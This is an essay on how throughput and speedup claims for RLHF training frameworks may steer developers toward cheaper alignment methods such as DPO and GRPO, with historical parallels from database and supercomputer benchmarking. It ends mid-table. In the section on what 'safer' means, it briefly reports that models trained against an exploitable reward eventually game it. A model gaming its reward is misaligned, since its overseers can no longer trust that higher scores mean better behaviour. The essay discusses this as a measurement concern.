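# Speed claims for alignment training software and their influence on which alignment methods are used

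## Alignment methods, the software that runs them, and what throughput measures

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model that can already predict text, so that it behaves as they or its users intend. The procedure they follow is called an alignment method. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model then trains to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

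Most of these models are too large for a single GPU, the type of processor on which most AI training runs. Developers therefore run alignment methods through a training framework, software that spreads the models over many GPUs, moves data between them and schedules the work. Open-source examples include DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and verl.

Framework builders advertise speed with figures such as "15x faster" than a competitor. Speed matters to developers because a training run can occupy a cluster for days. But some alignment methods need much less computation than others, and those methods may or may not produce the best-behaved models. It therefore matters what the speed figures measure and whether they lead developers to choose methods that need less computation over safer ones.

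### One iteration of PPO-based RLHF

Much subsequent RLHF follows the pattern of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team first trained GPT-3 on example answers written by people. Labellers then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that usually needs four models at once. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind verl, divides each iteration into three stages.

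In the generation stage, the actor (the language model being trained) writes an answer to each prompt in a batch, while the other three models are idle. Researchers call each answer a rollout, and use the same word for the stage. The software also stores the probability the actor gave to each token (a word or part of a word) for use in the update.

**Score.** The other three models now process the finished answers. The reward model gives each answer a number. The reference model, a frozen copy of the actor from before reinforcement learning began, computes how probable it would have made each token. The critic estimates, at each point in the answer, how much reward to expect. None of the three writes any text, so each needs only a single pass. The software then combines the first two results:

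adjusted reward = reward − β × log(actor's probability of the answer ÷ reference model's probability of the answer)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the actor could drift toward odd text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable. An answer's advantage is roughly its reward minus the critic's estimate, so it is positive if the answer turned out better than expected.

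The update stage makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. PPO limits the size of the change by clipping. With a clip range of 0.2, once a token with a positive advantage is 1.2 times as probable as it was at generation, raising its probability further does not improve the actor's objective. This stage also trains the critic to make more accurate estimates. The reward model and the reference model do not change. The software then copies the actor's new weights to the part of the system that generates text, and the cycle restarts. For an actor with 70 billion parameters, Sheng and colleagues put the size of that copy at 140 gigabytes per iteration.

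Of the four models, the reward and reference models need memory only for their weights. The actor and critic also need memory for gradients and optimizer states, the running quantities that training uses to compute each weight update. The critic therefore needs more memory than the reward or reference model when all three are the same size.

### What DPO and GRPO remove

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model, the critic and the whole generation stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal as RLHF, high reward with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. They showed that the best possible actor for that goal already contains the reward. For any answer, the reward equals β times the log of the actor's probability divided by the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When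 two answers to the same prompt are compared, that last term cancels. One can therefore skip the reward model and train on preference pairs with the loss

loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer])

where the log-ratio is log(actor's probability ÷ reference model's probability) and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Only the actor and the reference model remain. Somebody still has to generate and label the pairs, but this happens once, before training, or not at all if the developer reuses a public dataset. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO on tasks such as summarisation, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

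Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes only the critic. The actor writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group's average takes the place of the critic's estimate:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the actor answers a maths problem four times and gets one answer right, where a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though generating them took the full amount of computation. In the original version, a reward model scores the answers. On maths and programming tasks, developers often replace it with a verifiable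 reward, a check such as a unit test or a known answer, which leaves two of the four large models.

Whether GRPO uses fewer resources than PPO depends on whether one measures memory or generation. GRPO saves the critic's memory, but *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than PPO.

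### Throughput and its formula

Most speed figures for training frameworks rest on throughput or on its inverse, the time per iteration. Sheng and colleagues define it as

throughput = (prompt tokens + answer tokens in one batch) ÷ seconds for one iteration

Their standard workload has 1,024 prompts, each with 1,024 tokens and a 1,024-token answer, for a total of 1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens per iteration. If an iteration took 200 seconds (an assumed figure), throughput would be about 10,486 tokens per second, or 655 tokens per second per GPU on 16 GPUs. Speedup is the baseline system's time divided by the new system's time on the same work.

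The formula counts each token once, however many models process it. If dropping the critic cut the 200-second iteration by 20 seconds, throughput would rise to 11,651 tokens per second without any improvement in the software. Adding a model would lower throughput. Throughput can therefore be used to compare two frameworks running the same method, but a difference between two methods mostly reflects how much work each does per token. The formula also counts prompt and answer tokens equally, although the actor processes a prompt far faster than it generates an answer, so throughput also depends on the relative lengths of prompts and answers.

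### Why generation dominates

A language model can read a long text in one pass but has to write one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes generation as by far the slowest stage for this reason. Long answers slow training further, because in the usual synchronous setup the update can't start until the slowest answer in the batch is finished, and other GPUs sit idle in the meantime.

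If generation takes 80% of the 200 seconds, or 160 seconds, and a new inference engine makes it five times faster, generation falls to 32 seconds. The other 40 seconds don't change, so the iteration takes 72 seconds and is 2.8 times faster overall. Even if generation took no time, those 40 seconds would limit the overall speedup to a factor of five. In general, if generation takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*), which is Amdahl's law.

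Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, measured the 80% share for generation with a 7-billion-parameter model. But the stage timings in the same paper imply lower shares for that model size, about 56% in OpenRLHF (263 of 471 seconds) and 69% in DeepSpeed-Chat (590 of 855 seconds). Part of the difference between the two systems is expected, because OpenRLHF had already sped up generation. In the next version of the paper, where the workload had moved to long chains of reasoning, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) wrote that generation often takes over 90% of the runtime.

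Other measurements vary just as widely. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed a workload with fairly short, production-style answers. *History Rhymes* (2025) gives shares for maths training with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives shares for two stages of one project, a brief early stage and a later one with long reasoning. The last column below applies Amdahl's law to each share.

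| Measurement | Generation's share of time | Overall speedup if generation is 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, early stage, 30B model | 23% | 1.2 |
| Gholipour and colleagues, shorter answers | 49% | 1.6 |
| Hu and colleagues (2024), OpenRLHF timings | 56% | 1.8 |
| Hu and colleagues (2024), DeepSpeed-Chat timings | 69% | 2.2 |
| Hu and colleagues (2024), profiling result | 80% | 2.8 |
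| *CantoneseLLM v2*, later stage, 30B model | 87% | 3.3 |
| *History Rhymes*, maths | 91% | 3.7 |

The same improvement in generation can therefore produce an overall speedup of anywhere from 1.2 to 3.7 times, depending on the workload. A framework builder who tests on long answers will report a bigger gain than one who tests on short answers, and both will be right. DPO training doesn't get faster at all, because it involves no generation.

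### Speed, time to quality and total cost

People use "efficient" for at least three properties of a training system, and throughput is only the easiest to measure. Developers usually want a model of a certain quality soon, so a closer measure of what they want is time to quality, the time a system needs to reach a fixed score on a fixed test. Suppose the 72-second system above needs 1,500 iterations to reach the target score, because something in its design makes each update less useful, while the 200-second system needs 500. The "2.8 times faster" system would then take 30 hours, and the other just under 28.

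Researchers who design general machine learning benchmarks adopted time to a target quality as their measure years ago. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) lists techniques, such as larger batches and lower numerical precision, that speed up each pass over the data but can leave the model less accurate on new data. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) adds that this loss of accuracy may show only after a complete training run. A benchmark that times a few iterations cannot detect it. MLPerf Training, the industry's standard test, therefore times how long systems take to reach a target quality. Its November 2026 round included reinforcement learning after pre-training, as Koparkar (2026) reported for the chipmaker NVIDIA in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*. NVIDIA used the results to promote its chips, not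 to rank training frameworks.

Research on reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually does not measure speed and learning together. Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the resources needed to reach a target quality, and count how many of 80 published techniques come with the evidence to judge it. Fifty have figures only for faster execution, seventeen only for needing fewer or shorter rollouts, and twelve for both. The remaining one makes a claim without a number. Readers cannot convert the speedups of the first fifty into time saved on a finished model, although the missing figures do not show that those techniques harm learning.

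Total cost also includes human labels, engineers' time and failed runs. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Computing was a modest part of the budget, so doubling throughput would have changed the total very little. The final 175-billion-parameter model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second).

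The balance looks different for a developer who starts from someone else's model and uses automatic checks instead of labellers. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, while continued pre-training, supervised training and preference optimisation took 327 combined. Failed attempts at the reinforcement learning stage took another 775, nearly a third of all the reinforcement learning hours. Both throughput and reliability therefore have a large effect on how much compute such a team uses.

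### What "safer" means

A method counts as safer here only if the models it produces do better on measured outcomes, from the same starting model and with comparable data. Treating a method as safer because it uses more models and more human input would settle the question by definition. The two outcomes that matter most are the harmful-response rate and resistance to gaming the reward. The harmful-response rate is the share of a fixed set of prompts to which the model gives an answer that raters or an independent classifier judge harmful. Resistance to gaming the reward means that when the training reward rises, independent judges or tests also find the answers better. *What Broke & Why* reports from experience that if a model can satisfy a reward the wrong way, it eventually does.

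Neither outcome is easy to measure. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because the judgement depended too much on guesses about how the answer would be used. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when told to be toxic it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Their results also show that training compute is a poor proxy for safety. The least toxic model in their human evaluation had only supervised training, which took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, compared with 60 for InstructGPT. However, raters liked that model's answers least, and the team suspected that the answers were very short or degenerate. A harmful-response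 rate should therefore be reported with a measure of usefulness, because a model can get a low rate by saying almost nothing.

*Safe RLHF* (2023), a method built for safety, trains a separate cost model on labels that mark answers as safe or unsafe, which brings the number of models to five. The extra model necessarily adds computation, but experiments are needed to show whether it lowers the rate of harmful answers.

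### The argument in four premises

The worry about speed claims has a precedent in the idea of an alignment tax, the price in lost ability or added cost that a developer pays for a better-behaved model. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," Ouyang and colleagues wrote. They had in mind mainly a loss of performance on other tasks. Applied to computing costs and the figures that advertise them, the argument needs four premises:

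1. **Speed figures influence which framework developers choose.** One team at least chose to test for speed: for *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers ran two frameworks, TRL and verl, to find out which had the higher throughput, and measured up to 2.5 times more with verl. They relied on their own test, however. The premise concerns published figures too, and developers may care more about documentation, supported models or what colleagues already use.
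2. **The framework limits which alignment methods developers use.** If a framework has no code for a cost model, a team that wants one must write it. How binding this is depends on how hard the software is to extend and how easily teams switch.
3. **The figures favour cheap methods.** A method with fewer models yields more tokens per second on the same machines. On the other hand, faster generation lowers the cost of PPO and does nothing for DPO's training loop, so competition over speed could also bring expensive methods within reach.
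4. **The cheap methods are less safe.** This has to hold for harmful-response rates or reward gaming, and for particular methods, since DPO and GRPO save on different things.

The conclusion that speed claims push developers toward less safe training follows only if all four premises hold for the same methods. Speed figures could badly mislead buyers of computing time without affecting safety if the method the figures favour is as safe as the one it replaces.

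## Database benchmarks: the Wisconsin tests, the ban on publishing results, and the rules that followed

Vendors of database software have argued over published speed figures since the early 1980s. Their disputes are relevant to training frameworks because the speed of both kinds of software depends heavily on settings, hardware and workload, so users can't easily check published figures. Over four decades the database industry has tried both banning independent tests and auditing every official result.

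### The Wisconsin benchmark

In 1981 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was finishing DIRECT, an experimental machine that ran database queries on several processors at once. No standard test existed to measure its speed, so he designed one with Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill. They ran it on DIRECT and several other systems and published the results in 1983, naming the products.

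The team used artificial data to control how much work each query caused. As DeWitt explains in *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, the original database had one table of 1,000 rows and two of 10,000, with column values in known patterns. A column named "four" held only the numbers 0 to 3, so a query for one of those numbers always returned a quarter of the table. The 32 queries covered the basic operations of a relational database: selecting rows, removing duplicates, joining tables, computing totals and minimums, and changing data. Many came in several versions, with and without an index (a lookup structure that can save the system from reading a whole table). The testers averaged results over several equivalent queries and alternated between two copies of the data to keep rows left in memory by one query from speeding up the next. All the systems except DIRECT ran on the same hardware.

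On most selection queries, Oracle was about five times slower than two competitors, INGRES and the IDM 500. On one join without an index, Oracle and the IDM 500 each took more than five hours, while the commercial version of INGRES took about two minutes. The query matched the rows of two 10,000-row tables but needed only a tenth of the second table. Oracle and the IDM 500 could join tables only with nested loops, which compare each row of one table with each row of the other. That takes 10 million comparisons if the system discards the unneeded rows first and 100 million if it joins first, as some early products did. INGRES could instead sort both tables and then read through them side by side.

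An index narrowed the gap. DeWitt later described the systems as similar with an index, but in the 1983 figures, reprinted in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired*, Oracle still took about nine times as long as INGRES on the same join. The team seems unlikely to have favoured its own machine, DIRECT, since it did poorly too.

In an interview for *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), DeWitt said that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, telephoned the head of DeWitt's department and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university did not fire him. DeWitt also gives a milder version in his own chapter, without names, in which the head of one company repeatedly complained to the department that the test had misrepresented his product.

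Vendors took the benchmark seriously because the published results named their products. They responded with new numbers at each release and fixed the weaknesses the tests had exposed, so the large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared. DeWitt's group later wrote two tests for many simultaneous users, which the original lacked, but measured only one system with each to avoid another fight. Vendors ignored these tests, and DeWitt came to see that caution as a mistake.

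### The DeWitt clause

Oracle and then most other large vendors added a licence term that forbids customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's consent. People in the industry call it the DeWitt clause. IBM's licence instead allowed publication if the tester disclosed the complete method, used current software and followed IBM's tuning advice.

A consent rule biases the test results that buyers see, because a vendor has little reason to approve publishing a test that its product lost. The rule also hampers research. In *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, Olsson and Xin give it as a main reason why academic papers compare unnamed systems under labels such as "DBMS-X".

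The two were writing for Databricks, a data-analysis company that replaced its own clause with a reciprocal one in November 2021. Under the new term, a competitor that benchmarks Databricks gives up the right to stop Databricks from benchmarking its products. *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (Small Datum, 2020) noted that Amazon's cloud business had such a term by January 2020. Snowflake, a rival of Databricks, loosened its policy within days of the Databricks change. The database company PlanetScale followed more recently, and Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking* printed its new terms. Testers may publish results if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test, but they may not publish results for features still in beta.

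Vendors have therefore only partly retreated from the ban on publishing results, and they can obstruct testers without one. In June 2026 Databricks showed a chart in which ClickHouse, a competing database, "crashed" under load while a new Databricks engine kept going. *Benchmarks and Obscurantism* (melvyn, 2026), a reply from ClickHouse's product manager, objected that Databricks had not disclosed the hardware, settings or cost. Access to the new engine was restricted, and the manager's request for it was still awaiting approval when the reply appeared.

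DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and verl are open source, so anyone can run them and publish timings without asking permission. A developer who doubts a speed claim about them can check it if they have the GPUs and enough detail about the original test.

### DebitCredit and the TPC

Database vendors in the 1980s competed mainly for customers such as banks, whose systems had to process many small transactions at once. The Wisconsin benchmark was of little use to these buyers because it simulated a single user. Many vendors instead used TP1, a test from IBM that imitated cash-machine transactions. TP1 inflated results by leaving out the network and the pauses of human users, and nobody supervised how vendors ran it.

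In April 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others anonymously published a stricter test, DebitCredit, in the trade magazine *Datamation*. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) lists its main requirements. The test covered the whole system, including the network and the users' terminals. The number of users and the size of the database had to grow with the claimed speed, and 95% of transactions had to finish within a second. Vendors had to publish the total cost of the system, including five years of maintenance.

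DeWitt thought it was a poor test of a database because it could not detect whether a system had a query optimizer, the component that decides how to carry out a query. He thought it was popular partly because it reduced each system to one number, transactions per second. Throughput appeals as a measure of training frameworks for the same reason.

DebitCredit had good rules, but nobody enforced them. Vendors published DebitCredit results after deleting the requirements that slowed their systems down, and by Shanley's account the marketing claims became worse. On 10 August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Its first benchmark, TPC-A, followed in November 1989. TPC-A relaxed the time limit to two seconds for 90% of transactions, but added tests that the database protected its data. It also required a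 full disclosure report, a public document with all the test data.

The main figures were transactions per second and price per transaction:

price per transaction = total price of the system ÷ transactions per second

Silicon Graphics' *TPC Benchmark A Full Disclosure* (1994) shows the price calculation for a system running Oracle's software. The hardware, software and maintenance cost $11,137,661 after discounts, and the system processed 2,049.71 transactions per second, so the price was $5,433.77 per transaction per second. The rules required the price to include ten terminals for each transaction per second, about 20,500 in this case. A vendor could still reach a record speed by adding machines, but the published price would include them.

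TPC-A results rose from 33 transactions per second in July 1990 to a peak of 3,692, a factor of about 111. Shanley, who ran the TPC, denied that real systems had improved that much. Hardware and software had become faster, and vendors had fixed faults that the test exposed, but results also rose because the first systems tested were barely tuned and vendors learned from one another how best to run the test.

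### Discrete transactions and the rule against benchmark specials

In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of building a benchmark special, a feature meant only to raise its TPC-A score. The feature was an option in the Oracle7 database called "discrete transactions". According to an Oracle manual quoted in *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* (1992), with this option the database held back all of a transaction's changes until the end. It kept the log entries in a separate area of memory, then wrote them to the log file and applied the changes directly to the data.

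This shortened the work per transaction but came with restrictions, such as not being able to write to the same page of data twice in one discrete transaction, as a user pointed out in *Re: Discreet transactions?* (1994). That restriction was not a problem for TPC-A, because its one transaction only changed an account, a teller's record and a branch's record and added a line to a history. Tech Monitor reported that the Standish Group found the option bypassed many of Oracle7's data safeguards and kept only enough to pass the test. Few if any customers could use it in a real application. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had all published audited results with it on their machines.

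Oracle correctly replied that it had followed the rules. The specification required commercially available software, which Oracle7 was, and did not ban benchmark specials. Berenson (1993), an engineer at DEC, which sold a competing database, made the best case for caution about such a ban in *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article*. Berenson pointed out that DEC's database also had tuning features that suited only some customers, and asked how a vendor could prove that a feature was not a special, and whether one customer using it would be enough or it would take ten.

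A former DEC engineer recalled in *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007) that the company added a feature inspired by a benchmark only if some class of real applications could use it. DEC's engineers could think of no such application for discrete transactions, and the company pushed hard for a rule. One could similarly ask the builder of a training framework whether a developer would turn on a given setting in a run whose model they meant to keep.

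In September 1993 the TPC adopted Clause 0.2, which prohibits benchmark specials, meaning systems, products, technologies or pricing whose main purpose is a better TPC result "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". The clause took effect in June 1994, and the revised TPC-A specification is dated 7 June (TPC, 1994). Oracle chose not to test its discrete transactions option against the new rule and withdrew all its results by October. The TPC never decided whether the option had been a benchmark special.

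The council also created a group of certified auditors, who had to approve every result before publication. Until then, it had mainly relied on reviewing disclosure reports after vendors had already advertised the figures. But audits only check compliance with the rules, and auditors had correctly passed the disputed results because no rule prohibited them. Auditing became useful against benchmark specials only once Clause 0.2 gave auditors a rule to enforce.

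Conflict had prompted the TPC's earlier reforms as well. Abuse of DebitCredit led to the council's founding and its disclosure reports. Rivals' complaints about the first TPC results led to a formal challenge procedure, and misleading advertisements led to the fair-use rules of June 1991. In each case competitors had a commercial reason to find the fault and press for a remedy.

The ban on special pricing proved harder to apply. IT Market Strategy's *Additional Caveats Obscure Oracle's TPC Benchmark* (2009) relayed a comparison of two published results. IBM's price covered permanent licences and round-the-clock support, while Oracle's covered three-year licences and a support plan limited to ten online requests per server. Some customers might buy that plan, so Oracle's pricing was arguably legitimate, but the two prices were not for the same thing.

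### Precomputed answers and the end of TPC-D

TPC-D tested a different kind of work: the long analytical queries that managers run on large stores of business data. The TPC's pages give both April 1994 and April 1995 as the date members approved it; the later date fits better with the first result, from December 1995. Its 17 queries were a severe test in 1995. The designers meant them to represent the work of users whose questions nobody could know in advance.

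The vendors knew all 17 queries in advance. *TPC Benchmark Status* (Shanley, 1999) explains that new database technology let them store answers, or near-answers, before the test began. When a query arrived, the database recognised it and fetched the stored result, called a materialized view, almost at once. To add up a year's sales by region, for example, a database would normally have to read every sale, which could mean billions of rows, but with a materialized view it reads only one row per region.

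A publicity stunt showed how much benchmark results could vary. In November 1998 Ellison offered $1 million to anyone who could make Microsoft's database run one TPC-D query at even a hundredth of Oracle's speed. ESJ's *A Benchmark Battle Broadens* (1999) reports that Oracle had taken 71 seconds on a terabyte of data, using a $9.7 million system. The following January, IBM published a result of less than one second on a $6.1 million system. IBM used version 5.2 of its DB2 database, which introduced materialized views (stored query results), according to ESJ's *Materialized Views Bring Queries to New Heights* (1999). IBM's system had twice as many processors, each somewhat faster, but that could hardly account for a 71-fold difference, so the stored results probably explain most of it. Microsoft (1999) then announced that it had solved the same business problem as fast as Oracle for less than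 a sixteenth of the cost.

Materialized views were useful outside the benchmark, because many companies run the same reports every week and gain from having the answers ready, so they were not a benchmark special. A developer, Serge Rielau, made this point in a comment on Software Memories' *Historical significance of TPC benchmarks* (2009), and gave them as an example of the product improvements that TPC tests had caused. But they also meant that TPC-D no longer measured how fast a system handled an unexpected question, and the rule against specials could not prevent this because the feature was useful.

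The TPC's members voted to split TPC-D in two, and the TPC lists it as obsolete from 6 April 1999. TPC-R, for routine reports, allowed precomputed answers, but TPC-H, for unexpected questions, did not. Vendors and users had also found TPC-D's two performance scores confusing, so each new benchmark had only one. Nambiar and Poess report in *The Making of TPC-DS* that TPC-R attracted little interest and that the TPC retired it in 2006. They add that TPC-H had a milder form of the old weakness, since engineers still knew its queries beforehand and could tune for them.

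A fixed workload for training frameworks would encourage the same kind of tuning. If every developer timed the standard case of 1,024-token prompts and 1,024-token answers, for example, they could optimise for answers of equal length. That would help little in real training, where answers vary in length.

### Databricks against Snowflake

On 2 November 2021 Databricks announced an audited record on TPC-DS, the 99-query successor to these tests, with 100 terabytes of data. Its score was 32.9 million, compared with 14.9 million for the previous holder, Alibaba. The company also publicised a separate comparison with Snowflake, run by researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Blocks and Files' *Snowflake rebuts DataBricks' Snowflake performance comparison as lacking integrity* reports that the researchers found Databricks 2.7 times faster than a Snowflake system of similar size, and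 7.4 times cheaper at ordinary prices.

The audit covered only the record. The dispute with Snowflake was about a "power run", in which the system answers the 99 queries once. An official TPC-DS score also depends on running several streams of queries at once and on updating the data. A reader who saw both announcements together could easily mistake the comparison with Snowflake for an audited one.

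Ten days later, Snowflake's founders published results from their own run of Snowflake in *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity* (2021). The queries took 3,760 seconds, less than half the time Databricks had reported for Snowflake. Snowflake said its configuration was half the size of the one Databricks had used for its own power run. At $256 an hour, the queries cost $267, whereas Databricks had put Snowflake's cost at $1,791. Databricks' own audited power run had taken 3,527 seconds and cost $275.

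| | Barcelona researchers ran Snowflake | Snowflake ran Snowflake |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake's cost for the 99 queries | $1,791 | $267 |
| Databricks' speed relative to Snowflake's | 2.7 times | 1.07 times |
| Snowflake's cost relative to Databricks' | 7.4 times | 0.97 times |

Nearly all of the advantage disappeared when Snowflake configured its own system. In 1991 the computer scientist David Bailey had already listed comparing a tuned system with a rival's untuned one as a misleading practice in supercomputing. But Snowflake's figures are not neutral either. The company took the better of two successive runs, priced the cheapest edition of its product and used data it had already loaded. In the same post it advertised a time of 2,597 seconds on a larger configuration still in preview, although it agreed that nobody should benchmark preview features.

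Databricks replied on 15 November that it stood by its results (Curated SQL, *Benchmarking Databricks vs Snowflake*). Customers could run Snowflake's script themselves for a few hundred dollars. Otherwise they had to rely on two incompatible figures, each from a party with an interest or from researchers whose setup one side rejected. When the first claim came out, Carl Olofson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, had warned in SiliconANGLE (2021) that a vendor that runs a benchmark alone "invariably configures the test to show the vendor's product to its best advantage". He wanted one independent laboratory to test all products on the same configuration.

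The argument did not change companies' habits for long. In June 2022 Databricks' chief executive claimed that its product delivered 30 times Snowflake's performance for the price, based on a TPC-DS run Databricks had not published, according to BigDATAwire's *Databricks Claims 30x Advantage in the Lakehouse, But Does It Hold Water?* (2022). Snowflake rejected the comparison.

In June 2026 Databricks reported that Snowflake took 22.5 seconds to run a set of TPC-H queries, while its own new engine took 13.2. It also reported that Snowflake "failed to run" with ten times as much data. Snowflake repeated both tests on its own system for *Why Real Workload Performance is the Metric that Matters* (2026). It finished the smaller test in 12.5 seconds and the larger one in 28.2, compared with Databricks' published time of 71 seconds on the larger test. Snowflake attributed the original failure to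 a timeout setting. Its results show that a reported failure can come from a setting that an experienced user would have changed, but they don't establish that its product is faster, because Databricks had not disclosed its hardware.

A speedup is a ratio, and a builder can raise it by improving the new system or by running the baseline badly. Readers of framework papers therefore need to know who configured the competing framework, which version they used, and whether its developers had a chance to correct the settings. ClickHouse gave Snowflake that chance in an earlier comparison of its own, then adopted all of Snowflake's suggestions and reran the test. This takes a builder little effort and removes the most common objection in advance.

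### Cost, control and age

The TPC's rules made results much easier to check but also expensive to produce. Shanley put the cost of running TPC benchmarks at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars per company. Small vendors and university groups can't easily pay that, and even a large vendor may decide that an unaudited blog post is better value. Snowflake's founders wrote in 2021 that the major database companies had largely stopped publishing new results. On 13 November 2026, the TPC's (2026) list for the current version of TPC-DS had three entries at 100 terabytes, one from Tencent and two from Alibaba Cloud. Neither Databricks nor Snowflake was on the list.

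The companies that the TPC ranks also govern it. Members write the specifications, vote on challenges to published results and decide when to retire a benchmark. Retiring TPC-D took a two-thirds majority. A vendor that does well on an old test has a reason to keep it. Still, the TPC has acted against powerful members, publicly reprimanding Oracle in September 2009 for breaking its fair-use rules. Vendors also know better than outsiders how a rival might exploit a loophole.

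The hardest problem to fix with rules is that benchmarks become outdated. By 1993 Berenson considered TPC-A obsolete. He estimated that competition over it and its sister test had made simple transactions about ten times more efficient, which had benefited nearly every customer, but that further tuning would bring them little. TPC-H became outdated in a different way. At its largest size, it modelled a retailer with 15 billion customers and 20 billion different parts, which Nambiar and Poess called "the dream of every CEO, but quite unrealistic".

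The TPC retired TPC-D four years after approving it. Alignment training changes faster. Hu and colleagues replaced the workload in their OpenRLHF paper when they revised it in 2025, a year after the first version. The reinforcement learning test in the November 2026 round of MLPerf, the nearest equivalent of the TPC for AI training, could become outdated just as quickly.

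## Supercomputer benchmarks: misleading speedups and algorithms chosen to suit the machine

Database vendors had a commercial reason to check their competitors' figures. Scientists who program supercomputers usually run both their own program and the one they compare it with, then publish the speed figures in research papers. Builders of training frameworks often do the same, so the mistakes that supercomputing researchers found in one another's papers are a better guide to framework claims than most database disputes are.

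### Bailey's twelve ways

Around 1990, the leading supercomputers were Cray machines with a few very fast processors. Rivals such as the nCUBE and the Connection Machine CM-2 combined hundreds or thousands of slower ones. In *Fooling the masses with performance results on parallel computers*, Hager recalls a question attributed to Seymour Cray: would you rather plough a field with two strong oxen or 1,024 chickens?

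David Bailey, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, saw colleagues struggle to get good speeds from the new machines and then present their results in a flattering way. *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses* (Bailey, 1991) gave them mock advice on how to make their results look even better. The article was aimed at researchers, but the magazine's editors changed "scientists" to "vendors" in the introduction, and some readers took it for an attack on manufacturers.

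The first item on the list is comparing one's own 32-bit results with someone else's 64-bit results. On many machines 32-bit arithmetic was nearly twice as fast, so precision alone could produce most of a twofold speedup. *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations* (Bailey, 2009) describes an award-winning paper that didn't state its precision where readers would expect it. Bailey inferred it from a passage about memory, which mentioned that each number took four bytes. Bailey accepted 32-bit results if the authors disclosed the precision and explained why it was sufficient. The same two conditions would suit training frameworks that generate rollouts in low precision.

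Another item is to time only an inner kernel, the small piece of code that does most of the arithmetic, and present its speed as that of the whole application. This leaves out start-up and data movement. A framework builder would do the same by quoting only the speedup of the generation stage. A fivefold speedup there can make the whole iteration faster by a factor of only 1.2.

In two items, Bailey advised readers to compare their program with untuned code on a Cray, or with an old program on an obsolete computer. Bailey (1992), in *Misleading Performance Reporting in the Supercomputing Field*, describes a real case in which a conference paper reported that code ran at 18 megaflops (million arithmetic operations per second) on a Cray-2 and at about 740 on a CM-2, some 41 times faster. A Cray works best on long rows of numbers, but the code went through a block of 16 × 16 × 32 numbers in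 rows of 16. Bailey rewrote it as one loop over all 8,192 numbers, and it ran at 160 megaflops.

That reduces the CM-2's advantage to less than a factor of five. A newer compiler probably accounts for some of the gain, though Bailey was sure that the rewritten code would have run much faster than 18 megaflops even with the older one. The comparison was still unequal, because the Cray used only one of its four processors and ran a small problem in 64-bit arithmetic, while the CM-2 apparently used 32-bit arithmetic on a larger problem.

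Authors can produce such a comparison without meaning to deceive. As Bailey points out, people who have spent months tuning a program for one machine may have little experience with the other. Anyone who builds a training framework is in the same position with competing frameworks.

Another paper's abstract stated that a quarter of a CM-2 matched one processor of a Cray-2, but the author had not run the program on a Cray-2. The claim was based on a timing from a Convex C210 and a rule of thumb, both given thirteen pages later, that the Convex was usually about a quarter as fast as a Cray-2 processor.

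### A plot and the timings behind it

Bailey also reconstructed a plot from a paper on a defence application. It compared run times on an nCUBE/10 and a Cray X-MP, and the nCUBE appeared to be faster at almost every problem size. The authors had printed the raw times as well, in minutes and seconds:

| Objects | nCUBE/10 | Cray X-MP | Faster machine |
|---|---|---|---|
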